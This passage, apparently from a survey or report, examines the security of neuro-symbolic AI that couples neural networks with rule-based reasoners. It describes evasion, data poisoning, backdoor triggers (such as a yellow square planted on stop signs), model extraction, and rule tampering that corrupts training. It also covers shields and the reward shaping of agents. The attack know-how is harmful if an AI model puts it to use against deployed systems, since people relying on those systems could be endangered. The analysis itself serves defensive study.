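# Neuro-symbolic AI and the security of systems that tightly couple learning and reasoning

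## Neural networks, symbolic reasoners and the first hybrid systems

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic programs, which reason or plan with explicit rules. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1990s, usually arguing that the combination improves reliability. Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026) that AI needs more than larger networks, citing large models' persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning. In *Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), d'Avila Garcez lists checking safety properties among the uses of the combination.

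In the simplest arrangement, the network passes its output to a rule-based reasoner and receives no feedback. In many current systems, the reasoner's conclusions shape the network's training, or the network's estimates guide the reasoner's search. This mutual dependence could make a system harder to attack, because the rules may exclude absurd outputs. It could also create new vulnerabilities, because a false rule might corrupt the network even if the attacker never had access to it. Some claims about both effects are supported by proofs or measurements, while others are still hypotheses.

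### What each part does

A self-driving car approaching a junction might use a camera to photograph the roadside sign, a neural network to classify the photograph, and a set of rules to determine what the car does next.

The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its input, x, is the photograph as a list of pixel values. Its output is a list of scores, one for each kind of sign, which add up to one and which engineers treat as probabilities. A photograph might score 0.97 for a stop sign, 0.02 for a priority-road sign (which gives the car right of way) and the remainder for everything else. Engineers train the network without writing down what a stop sign looks like. They collect thousands of photographs labeled with the right answers, run them through the network, and compute a number, the loss, that grows as the scores move away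 from the right answer. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. If f is the network, w its weights, y the right answer and L the loss, one step of training replaces w with w − η∇L(f(x), y), where ∇L collects the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights and η sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the network can classify photographs that were not in the training set. The neural module of a hybrid system is the part that engineers train on data, and it is usually a network of this kind.

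A neural network stores what it learns across all of its weights. In *Hybrid Neural Systems* (1999), a survey of the early hybrids, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre trace most of the strengths and weaknesses of networks to this fact. One poor weight seldom spoils an answer, and the network usually still labels a noisy photograph correctly if it is close to the training examples. But no single weight means "red" or "octagon", so an engineer cannot extract the part that recognises stop signs and install it in another car, or read off why a particular photograph got its label. Adding a new sign is also awkward, because training on the new photographs alone may erase what the network learned before. Engineers therefore have to mix in the original training set.

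The symbolic module works on symbols, discrete tokens such as "stop sign" or "junction" that stand for something a person can name. Its classic form is the expert system, a kind of program that researchers created in the 1970s and that spread widely in the 1980s. LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, an encyclopedia article, divides such a program into a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts to deduce new facts. The knowledge base of the car might contain three rules:

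- If the sign ahead is a stop sign, the car must halt at the line.
- If the sign ahead is a priority-road sign, the car may drive on.
- If the car must halt and the line is within braking distance, apply the brakes.

Given the facts "the sign ahead is a stop sign" and "the line is within braking distance", the engine derives "the car must halt" and then "apply the brakes". Anyone can later trace which rule produced each step. When the traffic law changes, someone edits a rule, without retraining. Planners, constraint solvers and proof checkers are also symbolic modules. They compute different things, but all work from explicit statements.

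Rules have their own weakness, which engineers call brittleness. They cover only the cases their writers thought of. McGarry and colleagues give the example of an alarm that goes off when a temperature is above 60 and rising, or when it is above 70. The rule doesn't specify what should happen at 55 and rising, or at 65 and falling, and each gap needs a further rule. Rules also can't do much with raw pixels. A programmer who tried to define a stop sign by the colour values of a photograph would need new rules for dusk, snow and a branch across the sign.

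Hybrid systems are appealing because the network can turn the photograph into a symbol that the rules can use. An intermediate symbol that the neural module predicts and the symbolic module reasons with is called a concept. In this example, the concept is the kind of sign. The inference engine has no access to the photograph, so it relies on the network's label. If the network labels a stop sign as a priority-road sign, the engine will reason validly to the dangerous conclusion that the car may drive on.

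### The first hybrids and the meaning of "tightly coupled"

Larry Medsker, an early cataloguer of hybrid systems, based his account on systems already in use. His *Hybrid Neural Network and Expert Systems* (1994) presented neural networks as the pattern-recognising side of intelligence and expert systems as its logical side. Its case studies included monitoring a nuclear plant, controlling a chemical tank and designing window glazing.

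Medsker also classified hybrids by how closely the two programs worked together. McGarry and colleagues report that, in this scheme, loosely coupled programs communicate through shared files, while tightly coupled and fully integrated programs communicate through shared memory. Two other classes hardly count as hybrids. In the standalone class, the network and the expert system do not interact. In the transformational class, developers build the same application as a network and as an expert system, then keep the more efficient version.

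One typical hybrid system of the period detected faults in the bearings of large motors and fans from their vibration. Sensors produced a spectrum with far too many values to train a network on, so a preprocessing module first used simple rules of thumb to select the most informative ones. A neural network then classified the reduced data. The designers needed a network because several bearing faults show the same symptoms, which makes them hard to separate by rule. Finally, a rule-based module interpreted the network's output, reported the fault and followed its trend over time. The developers trained the networks on data from a purpose-built test rig and later on data from real plant, and McGarry and colleagues report that the system performed well enough to lead to several large projects. Each module had to finish before the next could start, and the rule-based module never passed its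 conclusions back to the network.

*HNS* (Klusch and Napiwotzki, 1993) describes a similar system for astronomy. A neural network classified stars from measurements of their light, and a semantic network, a graph of linked concepts, held astronomers' knowledge of the classes. A look-up in the graph completed the neural classification, according to *The Use of a Hybrid Neural System for the Classification of Stars* (Klusch, 1994).

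In Medsker's scheme, then, "tightly" described the channel through which two programs exchanged data, which has little to do with whether either program depends on the other. Two programs that retrained each other every night by swapping files would count as loosely coupled, while a strict one-way pipeline could run through shared memory and count as tightly coupled. McGarry and colleagues replaced Medsker's grades with three of their own: passive coupling by files, active coupling by shared memory, and interleaving by function calls, where one program directly invokes pieces of the other. They put the bearing analyser in the lowest grade, passive coupling, even though they describe its modules as connected by function calls, which define the highest grade. They evidently did so because data flowed only one way between the modules.

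Channel and dependence did tend to go together, since shared memory makes it easy to send information back. An expert system by Tirri, which McGarry and colleagues class as actively coupled, kept a set of small neural networks that each tested whether one predicate held (a predicate is a property or relation that the rules can mention). When the ordinary inference engine could not classify an input, the matching network classified it, and the system added the result to its store of facts. If the reasoner later failed to reach a satisfactory conclusion because such a fact was wrong, the system could retrain the network on the spot with the correct label. In the traffic example, a car built this way would adjust its sign recogniser whenever a wrong label kept its rules from reaching a satisfactory conclusion.

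Some early designers merged the neural and symbolic parts. KBANN, from the same decade, translated a rule base into the structure and starting weights of a network, then trained that network on examples, which allowed it to recover from errors in the original rules. But most hybrids kept two separate modules, largely because this was easier to build.

Present-day authors use "tightly coupled" in another sense, and not all in the same one. Much of the current discussion starts from a classification that Henry Kautz proposed in a 2020 lecture. Its six types range from ordinary networks with symbols as input and output to networks that would carry out symbolic reasoning internally. Schmid, in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity* (2026), presents it alongside Medsker's three grades as a more recent and widely recognised scheme. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) interpret Kautz's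 types in terms of coupling. They call a system tightly coupled when its designers have built the rules into the network's weights or its loss function. AlphaGo, a Go program whose tree search uses a neural network to judge positions, is only loosely coupled on this reading because the search and the network remain separate programs.

For security purposes, AlphaGo belongs with the closely bound systems, because tampering with either its search or its network can change what the other does. The search determines which positions the network evaluates, and the network's evaluations determine where the search goes next. A definition based on information flow captures this mutual dependence, while Medsker's channels and the location of the rules do not.

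### Sequential and entangled systems

*Security of AI-Systems* (Müller, Vogt and colleagues, 2022), a study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, defines a hybrid as sequential if information flows one way between its two modules, and as entangled if the modules depend on each other in any way. If N is the neural module and S the symbolic one, the possible sequential systems are N→S and S→N. An entangled system contains a loop, such as N→S→N, and information may pass around it any number of times. From here on, "tight coupling" means entanglement.

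The same study describes the first wave of hybrids as layered, and contrasts them with current systems, in which learning supports reasoning or the reverse. This description fits the bearing analyser and the star classifier but not Tirri's system, so the decades differ in how common entanglement was. Matthias Klusch, one of the study's authors, had built the star classifier almost thirty years earlier.

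Training and use need separate answers, because a system can be entangled during one and sequential during the other. Suppose the car's makers have no labels for their photographs of signs, but do have a record of whether a careful driver stopped or drove on at each junction. They can still train the network. For each photograph, the network proposes a kind of sign, the rules derive what the car should do, and the system compares that action with the driver's. A mismatch produces an error signal, which travels back through the rules and adjusts the network's weights. The network therefore depends on the rules during training. If the rule about stop signs were removed from the knowledge base, the network would learn something different from the same photographs.

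Once training ends, the makers freeze the weights and install the system in the car. The network then labels each photograph, and the rules use the label to operate the brakes. An engineer who inspected only the car would find a pipeline with no loop, although the rules affected every weight during training. If an attacker tampers with a rule during training, the labels themselves may change, whereas tampering with the same rule in the installed car changes only how the car responds to a label.

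Other systems stay entangled while in use. For example, the car's knowledge base might include a map. If the rules infer from the map that a junction is near and that a sign should stand on the right, the system crops that part of the camera image and sends it to the network. The network's output updates the facts, which may lead the rules to select another part of the image. The weights stay fixed, as Müller and colleagues assume for all the systems they consider, but the network's input depends on the rules' earlier conclusions. A false map entry could therefore keep the part of the image showing a real stop sign from reaching the network.

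| | Layered pipeline | Entangled system |
|---|---|---|
| What passes between the modules | The network's label for the sign goes to the rules | The label goes to the rules; an error signal, or a choice of where to look next, comes back |
| When | In use, once for each photograph | At every training step, or several times for one scene in use, or both |
| What changes as a result | The action of the car | The action of the car, and also the network's weights (in training) or its next input (in use) |

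### Four standard attacks

Snow on a stop sign may cause a car's neural network to misclassify it, and so may a sticker designed for that purpose. Engineers treat the snow as a safety problem and the sticker as a security problem, though Müller and colleagues concede that the line between the two is somewhat arbitrary. Within security, they distinguish more firmly between ordinary cyberattacks and attacks specific to AI. In an ordinary cyberattack, an intruder gets past a password and edits or copies files, and the remedy is better access control. Attacks specific to AI exploit weaknesses in the algorithm itself, and an attacker may be able to carry them out without breaking into anything.

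An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained system gives a wrong output. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input, such as a photograph x of a traffic sign, to raise the loss that training lowered. The goal is to find a change δ, small enough to escape notice, that makes the network give its top score on x + δ to the wrong traffic sign. In a well-known 2018 study that Müller and colleagues cite, Eykholt and colleagues worked out an altered image by experiment, printed it, and stuck it on a stop sign as stickers, which made the network misclassify the sign.

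An evasion attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs, among those the system handled correctly before the attack, on which the attack gets its intended result. For example, if a network correctly classifies 190 photographs of stop signs, an attacker might add stickers to make it label them as priority-road signs. If it then labels 152 as priority-road signs and gives 19 others a different wrong label, the targeted success rate is 152 out of 190, or 80 percent, and the untargeted rate is 171 out of 190, or 90 percent. In a hybrid system, the success rate can be high against the network but low against the whole system, because the rules may still lead to the right action. If the stickers make the network classify a stop sign as a no-entry sign,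 the concept is wrong, but the rules may still halt the car.

Data poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. Müller and colleagues compare it to teaching a child the difference between birds and fish using penguins and flying fish. Awkward examples force the learner to draw a more complicated boundary, and a good attacker picks ones that nobody notices are awkward. They describe the task as a search for the smallest change to a natural example that causes the largest rise in errors on test data. Carmakers would be vulnerable if they bought photographs from outside contractors, as companies with large training sets often do. A contractor's employee could slip in doctored photographs of stop signs, and the trained network would confuse stop signs with priority-road signs more often. Müller and colleagues doubt that anyone would use poisoning merely to lower accuracy, since the customer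 would notice the poor results, blame the data and demand better data. They also observe that a method that does not learn from data is immune to data poisoning. Handwritten traffic rules are therefore immune, though someone with access can still rewrite them. In a system that is entangled during training, a rewritten rule can have the same effect as a false label, because the network learns from what the rules derive.

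A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. For example, the attacker might add a few hundred photographs of stop signs that carry a small yellow square, all labelled "priority road". The network still learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, but it also learns that a yellow square means right of way. Tests on ordinary photographs give the customer no reason for suspicion, since none of them contains the square. Months later, the attacker sticks a yellow square on a real stop sign, and the network classifies it as a priority road sign. Müller and colleagues describe this kind of attack as poisoning that prepares a later evasion. That is accurate for this example, but a supplier who trains the network and sells it ready-made can also plant a backdoor without altering the buyer's data.

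Model theft, or model extraction, targets the trained system itself. A thief can copy the file that holds the weights, or can submit many photographs to the sign recogniser, record its answers, and train a second network to imitate it. The motive may be commercial, since good training data are expensive, or the thief may be preparing an evasion attack. With a copy, an attacker can compute the slopes that an evasion attack needs, try thousands of stickers in private, and bring only the best one to the junction. Privacy attacks use similar reverse engineering to recover information about the training data. Müller and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre whose public symptom checker could reveal whether a particular person had been a patient there. To imitate a whole hybrid, a thief also needs the rules, which are harder to get in some applications than in others. A company may guard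 its diagnostic rules closely, whereas much of what the car in the example has to obey is in the published traffic code.

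## Designs in which reasoning trains or constrains a learner

The makers of the car in the earlier example trained a sign recogniser from a record of a careful driver's actions, without labelling any signs. This works only if an error in the action can be propagated back through the rules to the network, which ordinary rules prevent. A rule either fires or does not, so a tiny change in the network's scores usually doesn't change the conclusion, and the gradient needed for training is then zero.

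Because a logical conclusion doesn't change smoothly, designers can instead compute its probability, which does, or convert each rule into a penalty on the network's outputs. If the learner chooses actions, they can also use the rules to adjust its rewards, block its actions or choose the situations it practises on. Some of these designs keep the rules in force after training and others discard them, which matters when an attacker can fool the network but can't change the rules.

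### Neural predicates in a logic program

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) computes probabilities of conclusions. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which each basic fact is true with a stated probability. The paper illustrates ProbLog with a burglar alarm. A burglary happens with probability 0.1, an earthquake with probability 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5. Under the program's rules, either event sets off the alarm, and Mary calls if the alarm rings and she hears it. She therefore calls when she hears the alarm and there is only an earthquake (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09), only a burglary (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04), or both (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01). ProbLog adds these to get a probability of 0.14 that she calls.

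DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities. The programmer declares a neural predicate, such as digit(image, number), and names the network that computes it. For each image the network returns ten probabilities, one per digit, and the program treats them as if someone had typed them in. The probability of an answer q is then

P(q) = Σ p(z₁ | x₁) × p(z₂ | x₂) × … × p(zₙ | xₙ)

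where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, z₁ to zₙ are the concepts assigned to them, and the sum runs over every assignment of concepts from which the rules derive q. Ordinary probabilistic facts, if the program has any, contribute factors of their own.

The standard test is digit addition. Each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits and their sum, and nobody labels the digits themselves. The program has one rule: the answer is the sum of the two numbers in the images. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, work through a pair of images that show 0 and 1, with a recorded sum of 1. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second image 0.2 and 0.6. Two assignments produce the right sum, so

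P(sum = 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

Training should push this probability towards 1. The loss is L = −ln P, which is 0.69 here and would be 0 if P were 1. Its slope with respect to P is −1/P = −2. The slope of P with respect to the first image's probability of being a 0 is 0.6, because 0.6 multiplies that probability in the sum. For its probability of being a 1, the slope is 0.2. The chain rule of calculus gives the slopes of the loss as −2 × 0.6 = −1.2 and −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. From there the network's usual training procedure works out the slope for every weight θ:

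dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ)

where the pᵢ are the network's output probabilities.

Although both slopes are negative, training raises the probability of 0 and lowers that of 1, because the ten probabilities for an image must add up to one and a gain for one digit takes from the others. The rules have turned the recorded sum into a label for each digit. For this image, the effect on the network is exactly that of a label reading "96 percent a 0, 4 percent a 1", because 0.48 of the total 0.50 came from reading the pair as 0 and 1.

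A false rule would reach the weights in the same way. Suppose someone edits the program during training so that it adds one to every sum. A recorded sum of 1 then fits only a pair of zeros, so the picture of a 1 gets the label 0 with certainty. The error reaches the network only through gradients, because Manhaeve and colleagues designed the logic program and the network as black boxes to each other, with the network sending only probabilities and the program returning only gradients.

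With 30,000 training pairs, the DeepProbLog digit-addition program reached 97.2 percent accuracy on new pairs, compared with 93.5 percent for an ordinary network that learned to map two images directly to one of the 19 possible sums. With 300 pairs, the accuracies were 67.2 and 23.6 percent, though DeepProbLog's varied a great deal between runs.

In another of the 2019 experiments, which bears more directly on security, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced a share of the recorded sums with random numbers from 0 to 18. With 60 percent of the sums replaced, DeepProbLog still scored 92.9 percent and the ordinary network 52.7 percent. At 80 percent, the scores fell to 46.4 and 8.8 percent, but explicitly including the possibility of noise in the program raised DeepProbLog's score to 73.2 percent. This is a mild test because random errors pull the network in different directions and partly cancel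 out, whereas someone who poisons data can choose errors that all pull the same way.

Training a network only on sums does not always teach it to recognize the digits. In one task, each example consisted of three images, the third showing the sum of the first two. The network quickly learned to classify every image as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. This is an early case of what researchers later named a reasoning shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rules but learns the wrong meanings for the concepts. Manhaeve and colleagues prevented it by adding a penalty for always predicting the same digit. A few labels can also help. In a task with pictures of two coins, where the training data recorded only whether the coins matched, 11 of 100 runs learned the intended meanings of heads and tails. Labeling one of the coins in ten examples raised that number to 92.

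After training, information flows only from the network to the program. The program uses the network's probabilities to compute a probability for each possible answer, and the system returns the likeliest. The rules limit which answers are possible, so the program cannot return 19 for two digits, whatever the images look like, because no two digits add up to 19. But the rules do not ensure that the network reads the digits correctly. If an evasion attack makes a 3 look like an 8, the program will add correctly and return a sum that is five too high. Backdoor experiments on DeepProbLog in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) found that the protection depended on whether the rules were compatible with the attacker's chosen output.

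Exact reasoning takes time because DeepProbLog must compile the relevant rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications before it can compute a probability. It uses the same circuit to compute gradients. Manhaeve and colleagues report that grounding and compiling took about 0.01 seconds per example for digit addition and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game. DeepProbLog can store and reuse circuits, and 19 circuits cover every addition of two digits, but larger rule sets produce larger circuits.

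### Rules as a penalty during training

A designer can also use the rules only during training, to calculate a penalty for the network, and leave them out of the finished system. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) describes this kind of penalty as a measure of how far the network is from encoding the knowledge base.

In *Logic Tensor Networks*, Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) use a fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. For example, a network might output a truth value a for "the photograph shows a stop sign" and b for "the photograph shows something red". In their preferred version of the logic, "not a" has the value 1 − a, "a and b" has the value ab, and "if a then b" has the value 1 − a + ab. The last formula gives the truth value of the rule "if the photograph shows a stop sign, it shows something red". All three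 formulas agree with ordinary logic when a and b are each 0 or 1.

For a photograph with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. The loss is one minus that, or 0.72. Since the loss equals a(1 − b), its slope is 0.8 with respect to a and −0.9 with respect to b. A step of training therefore lowers the network's confidence in the stop sign (a) and raises its confidence in the red (b). The rule alone doesn't show which of the two outputs was wrong. Without labelled photographs, a network could even satisfy the rule every time by never recognising a stop sign, because an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true.

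The rule is about all photographs, so the system must combine its truth values t₁ to tₙ on the individual ones. Badreddine and colleagues use the formula

1 − ((1/n) Σ (1 − tᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

in which the designer chooses p. For two photographs with truth values of 0.28 and 1, p = 1 gives the average, 0.64, and p = 2 gives 0.49. As p grows, the result approaches the worst value, 0.28. A small p therefore lets many good photographs mask a few serious violations.

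The loss for the whole system is one minus the combined truth value of the knowledge base. The knowledge base contains labels as well as rules, since a label such as "photograph 17 shows a stop sign" is also a formula. Unlike a false label, which concerns one photograph, a false rule can affect every photograph.

Semantic loss treats the network's outputs as probabilities instead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the loss for a rule, up to a constant factor, as

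−log Σ (Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ))

The sum runs over every true-or-false assignment that satisfies the rule. The first product covers the statements that are true in that assignment, and the second covers the false ones. For the stop-sign rule, only "stop sign but nothing red" violates the rule, and it has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other assignments have a total probability of 0.28, so the loss is −ln 0.28 = 1.27. The designer multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the network's ordinary loss.

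Semantic loss computes the same kind of sum as DeepProbLog, and Belle and Marcus observe that the two methods calculate gradients in essentially similar ways. According to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), however, semantic loss only accepts rules in propositional logic, which works with a fixed list of true-or-false statements, while DeepProbLog accepts rules in first-order logic, which also has variables and relations.

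The fuzzy truth value and the probability were both 0.28 for the stop-sign rule, but they can differ. The statement "the photograph shows a stop sign or it does not" is always true, so its probability is 1, but the fuzzy formulas give it only 0.75 at a = 0.5. Semantic loss depends only on which assignments satisfy a rule, so logically equivalent rules always produce the same loss, whereas a fuzzy penalty can change with the wording. Xu and colleagues encountered this when they wrote "exactly one class is correct" two ways in another fuzzy logic. One version always scored 1, the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, and neither gave the network a useful training signal.

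An attacker might be able to exploit this sensitivity to wording, because a reviewer could confirm that an edited knowledge base is logically equivalent to the old one and still miss a change in what the penalty trains the learner to do. This is a hypothesis, since Xu and colleagues did not study tampering.

One experiment measured how well a network follows a rule after training. The network had to find the shortest path through a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. It marked each connection as part of the path or not, and the rule required the marked connections to form an unbroken path from start to destination. Without the rule in the training loss, 7.0 percent of the network's predictions on new grids formed such a path. Adding the rule raised that share to 69.9 percent, though about three in ten predictions still broke it. The share of entirely correct predictions rose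 from 5.6 to 28.5 percent.

A network trained with a rule can still break it, because the finished system contains only the network. During training, the symbolic module evaluates the network's outputs against the rule and returns gradients. In use, that module is gone and nothing checks the outputs. Training lowers the average penalty on the training examples, which doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule on a new input, especially one designed by an attacker. Belle and Marcus also warn that a trained network may not obey the knowledge in its loss function. Because a trained system seldom satisfies its knowledge base completely, Badreddine and colleagues define logical consequence so that a formula counts as true once its value passes a threshold between one half and one.

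Editing the knowledge base after training therefore does not affect the trained network. Developers can enforce the rule during use by adding a separate check on the network's outputs, which makes the system a sequential hybrid.

### Rules for learners that act

In reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them, without being given right answers to copy. An agent driving a simulated car might earn points for progress and lose them for collisions.

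De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) used what they called restraining bolts to add rules to the rewards. As Müller and colleagues describe the method, an authority separate from the agent observes its own set of features in the world. It states its requirements in a temporal logic, which can express conditions on a whole sequence of events, such as "the car halts before it crosses the line". The agent learns to comply because it receives extra features and an extra reward.

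This works only if the reward is large enough. Suppose a car earns 8 points for running a stop sign, because that saves time, and 6 for halting first. A bolt that adds r points for halting makes it the better choice only if 6 + r is more than 8. With r = 1, the agent learns to run the sign. With r above 2, halting earns more, but the trained agent may still choose wrongly in a situation it has not met before.

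*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, describes shields as safety filters that block an agent's disallowed actions while the system runs. If the agent proposes to drive on and the facts include a stop sign, the shield rejects the action and the car has to take a permitted one, such as halting. Because the shield does this whatever the agent prefers, it could in principle stop even an agent with a backdoor from taking a dangerous action, as long as the rules cover that action and the facts are true. The facts are the weaker point, since a shield that gets them from a sign recogniser will act on the recogniser's mistakes.

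Developers can also run a shield during training. The agent then experiences only the actions that the shield allows, so it may never learn that the others are dangerous. If an attacker later disabled the shield, the agent might behave worse than one trained without a shield. This is a plausible inference from the design, not a measured result.

CriSGen, a system by Nonnengart and colleagues (2019), uses reasoning to choose what a self-driving car practises on. Müller and colleagues explain how it works:

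1. CriSGen starts from a simulated scene that the car handled well.
2. It generalises the scene into a formal description of many similar scenes, together with the car's manoeuvre.
3. It infers which of those scenes would end badly if the car behaved the same way again.
4. It picks concrete scenes from that set, as close as possible to the original, and the simulator turns them into camera, radar and ultrasound data for the learner.

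For example, suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is 30 metres away when a pedestrian steps into its lane. The pedestrian needs two seconds to cross the lane and the car arrives after three, so the car can safely hold its speed. If the pedestrian starts t seconds later, they are in the lane from t to t + 2, and the car hits them if t is between 1 and 3. The closest dangerous scene to the original therefore has a delay of one second. Holding its speed is no longer safe in that scene, so the car must learn to brake. CriSGen then receives the new manoeuvre in symbolic form and can generate further scenes in response.

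CriSGen runs only during training, so it can't stop the finished car from doing anything. It influences the car through the training scenes it supplies. If someone altered CriSGen's formal descriptions so that pedestrians never started late, it would give the car no practice with late starts, even though the car's rewards and network were unchanged.

| Method | What crosses in training | What crosses in use | Do the rules bind the action? |
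|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt | Extra rewards and features go to the agent, and its behaviour determines whether it earns them | The extra features, if the trained agent needs them as input | No |
| Shield | If switched on, proposed actions go to the shield and only permitted ones pass | Proposed actions go to the shield and only permitted ones pass | Yes, as far as the rules reach and the facts are true |
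| CriSGen | Scenes go to the learner and its manoeuvres come back | Nothing | No |

### Which of these designs researchers use now

DeepProbLog is still a common choice for research on neural predicates. Corallo and colleagues call it the most popular neuro-symbolic framework, and *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) explains how its approach to logical inference applies to DeepProbLog programs. Logic tensor networks are also still in use. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses them to forecast the course of business processes such as loan applications, and trains with the same loss of one minus the combined truth value. Belle and Marcus's 2026 overview presents both frameworks as representative of programs that combine neural outputs with logical rules, and lists semantic loss among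 the methods for training networks with formulas.

Mättas and colleagues cover work from 2020 to mid-2026, drawing on 152 papers. They count a system as neuro-symbolic only if explicit symbolic operations constrain, check or otherwise take part in its training or use. Penalties and shields both qualify under this definition. A language model that retrieves documents or calls outside tools qualifies only if a symbolic component executes or checks its output.

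Large language models have also made looser designs more common. In Logic-LM, an example from Belle and Marcus, a language model translates a question into logical formulas, and a separate program solves them but has no part in training the model. Belle and Marcus expect to see more of this separation as developers build on language models. If they are right, attacks that corrupt a network through the rules that train it will apply to a smaller share of new hybrids, but attacks on the symbols that a network passes to a reasoner will still be relevant to most.

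## Designs in which learning guides a planner, solver or proof search

In a second family of hybrids, the symbolic module finds the answer and the network helps it search. Exact search gets harder with every step because the possibilities multiply. If each player in the board game Go has 200 legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, positions. A network can reduce this number by estimating which moves are worth exploring and who is winning in the positions the search reaches.

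The learned component's estimates may be wrong, by accident or because of an attacker. A bad estimate only wastes time if the symbolic module checks the final answer exactly, but it can change the answer if the module stops when time runs out and acts on its best result so far.

### Tree search with a learned evaluation

The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 used two networks. One learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through play. The other learned to predict the winner when the first played against itself. DeepMind's engineers combined the trained networks with a tree search, so the networks and the search depended on each other only when the system was in use. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, also used the search during training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues,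 describes how it learned starting from random play, with no human games and little built-in knowledge beyond the rules.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network. For any position s, it computes (p, v) = f(s), where p gives a probability for each move and v estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search builds a tree in which each branch is a move. For each move it stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move. It then runs many simulations, each with three steps:

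1. **Select.** From the current position, follow the move with the highest score, Q + cP√(ΣN)/(1 + N), and repeat until reaching a position that the network has not yet evaluated. Here ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves at that position and c is a constant.
2. **Evaluate.** Run the network once on the new position to get its value and the probabilities of its moves.
3. **Back up.** Add one to N for every move on the path and update each Q with the new value.

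The first part of the score is higher for moves that have led to good positions, and the second is higher for moves with a high probability and few visits.

Suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C, with network probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c = 1, and let Q = 0 for unvisited moves. All three scores start at zero, so the example begins with the most probable move, A. The values below are from the player's point of view.

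| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value of the new position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.4 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B | +0.6 |

The second simulation goes one move deeper, to an opponent's reply that leaves the player in a bad position. The average for A drops to −0.2, and the search moves to B. After five simulations, A has two visits, B has three and C has none. Dividing these counts by five gives the search's move probabilities, π = (0.4, 0.6, 0). B now has the highest probability, although the network alone would have played A.

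These improved probabilities become training targets. The program plays whole games against itself, and for every position it records π and the eventual result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then lowers the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

where the last term discourages large weights θ. If the network gave the example position a value of 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second is −0.4 ln 0.6 − 0.6 ln 0.3 = 0.93. The network computes p from a raw score for each move, and the slope of the second term with respect to each raw score is p − π, which is 0.2 for A, −0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. A training step therefore makes B more probable and the other two less so. The next search starts from better probabilities, which in turn tend to produce better targets.

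In the first training run, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move and played 4.9 million games in about three days. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75 percent of games. The same network rated only 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Search therefore added 2,130 points even after training.

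*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied almost the same loop to other games. Its program, AlphaZero, played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish without losing. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Such a selective search depends heavily on the network's choice of positions. Suppose the network gives a strong reply a probability of only 0.001, while another move keeps an average value of at least 0.4. With c = 1, the strong reply still scores only 0.001 × √1600 = 0.04 after 1,600 visits to the position, so the search has never tried it. Researchers have since beaten strong Go programs by steering games into positions that the programs misjudge.

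An attacker could also target the rules of the game, which the search uses to generate positions and the program uses to decide who won each training game. If someone altered the scoring rule, false results would enter the loss as the game outcome z. AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only after it had won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this check. The check would probably not have caught an altered scoring rule, because the same rule would have scored the test games. This is an inference from the design, since neither paper studies tampering.

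### HyLEAP and planning with hidden information

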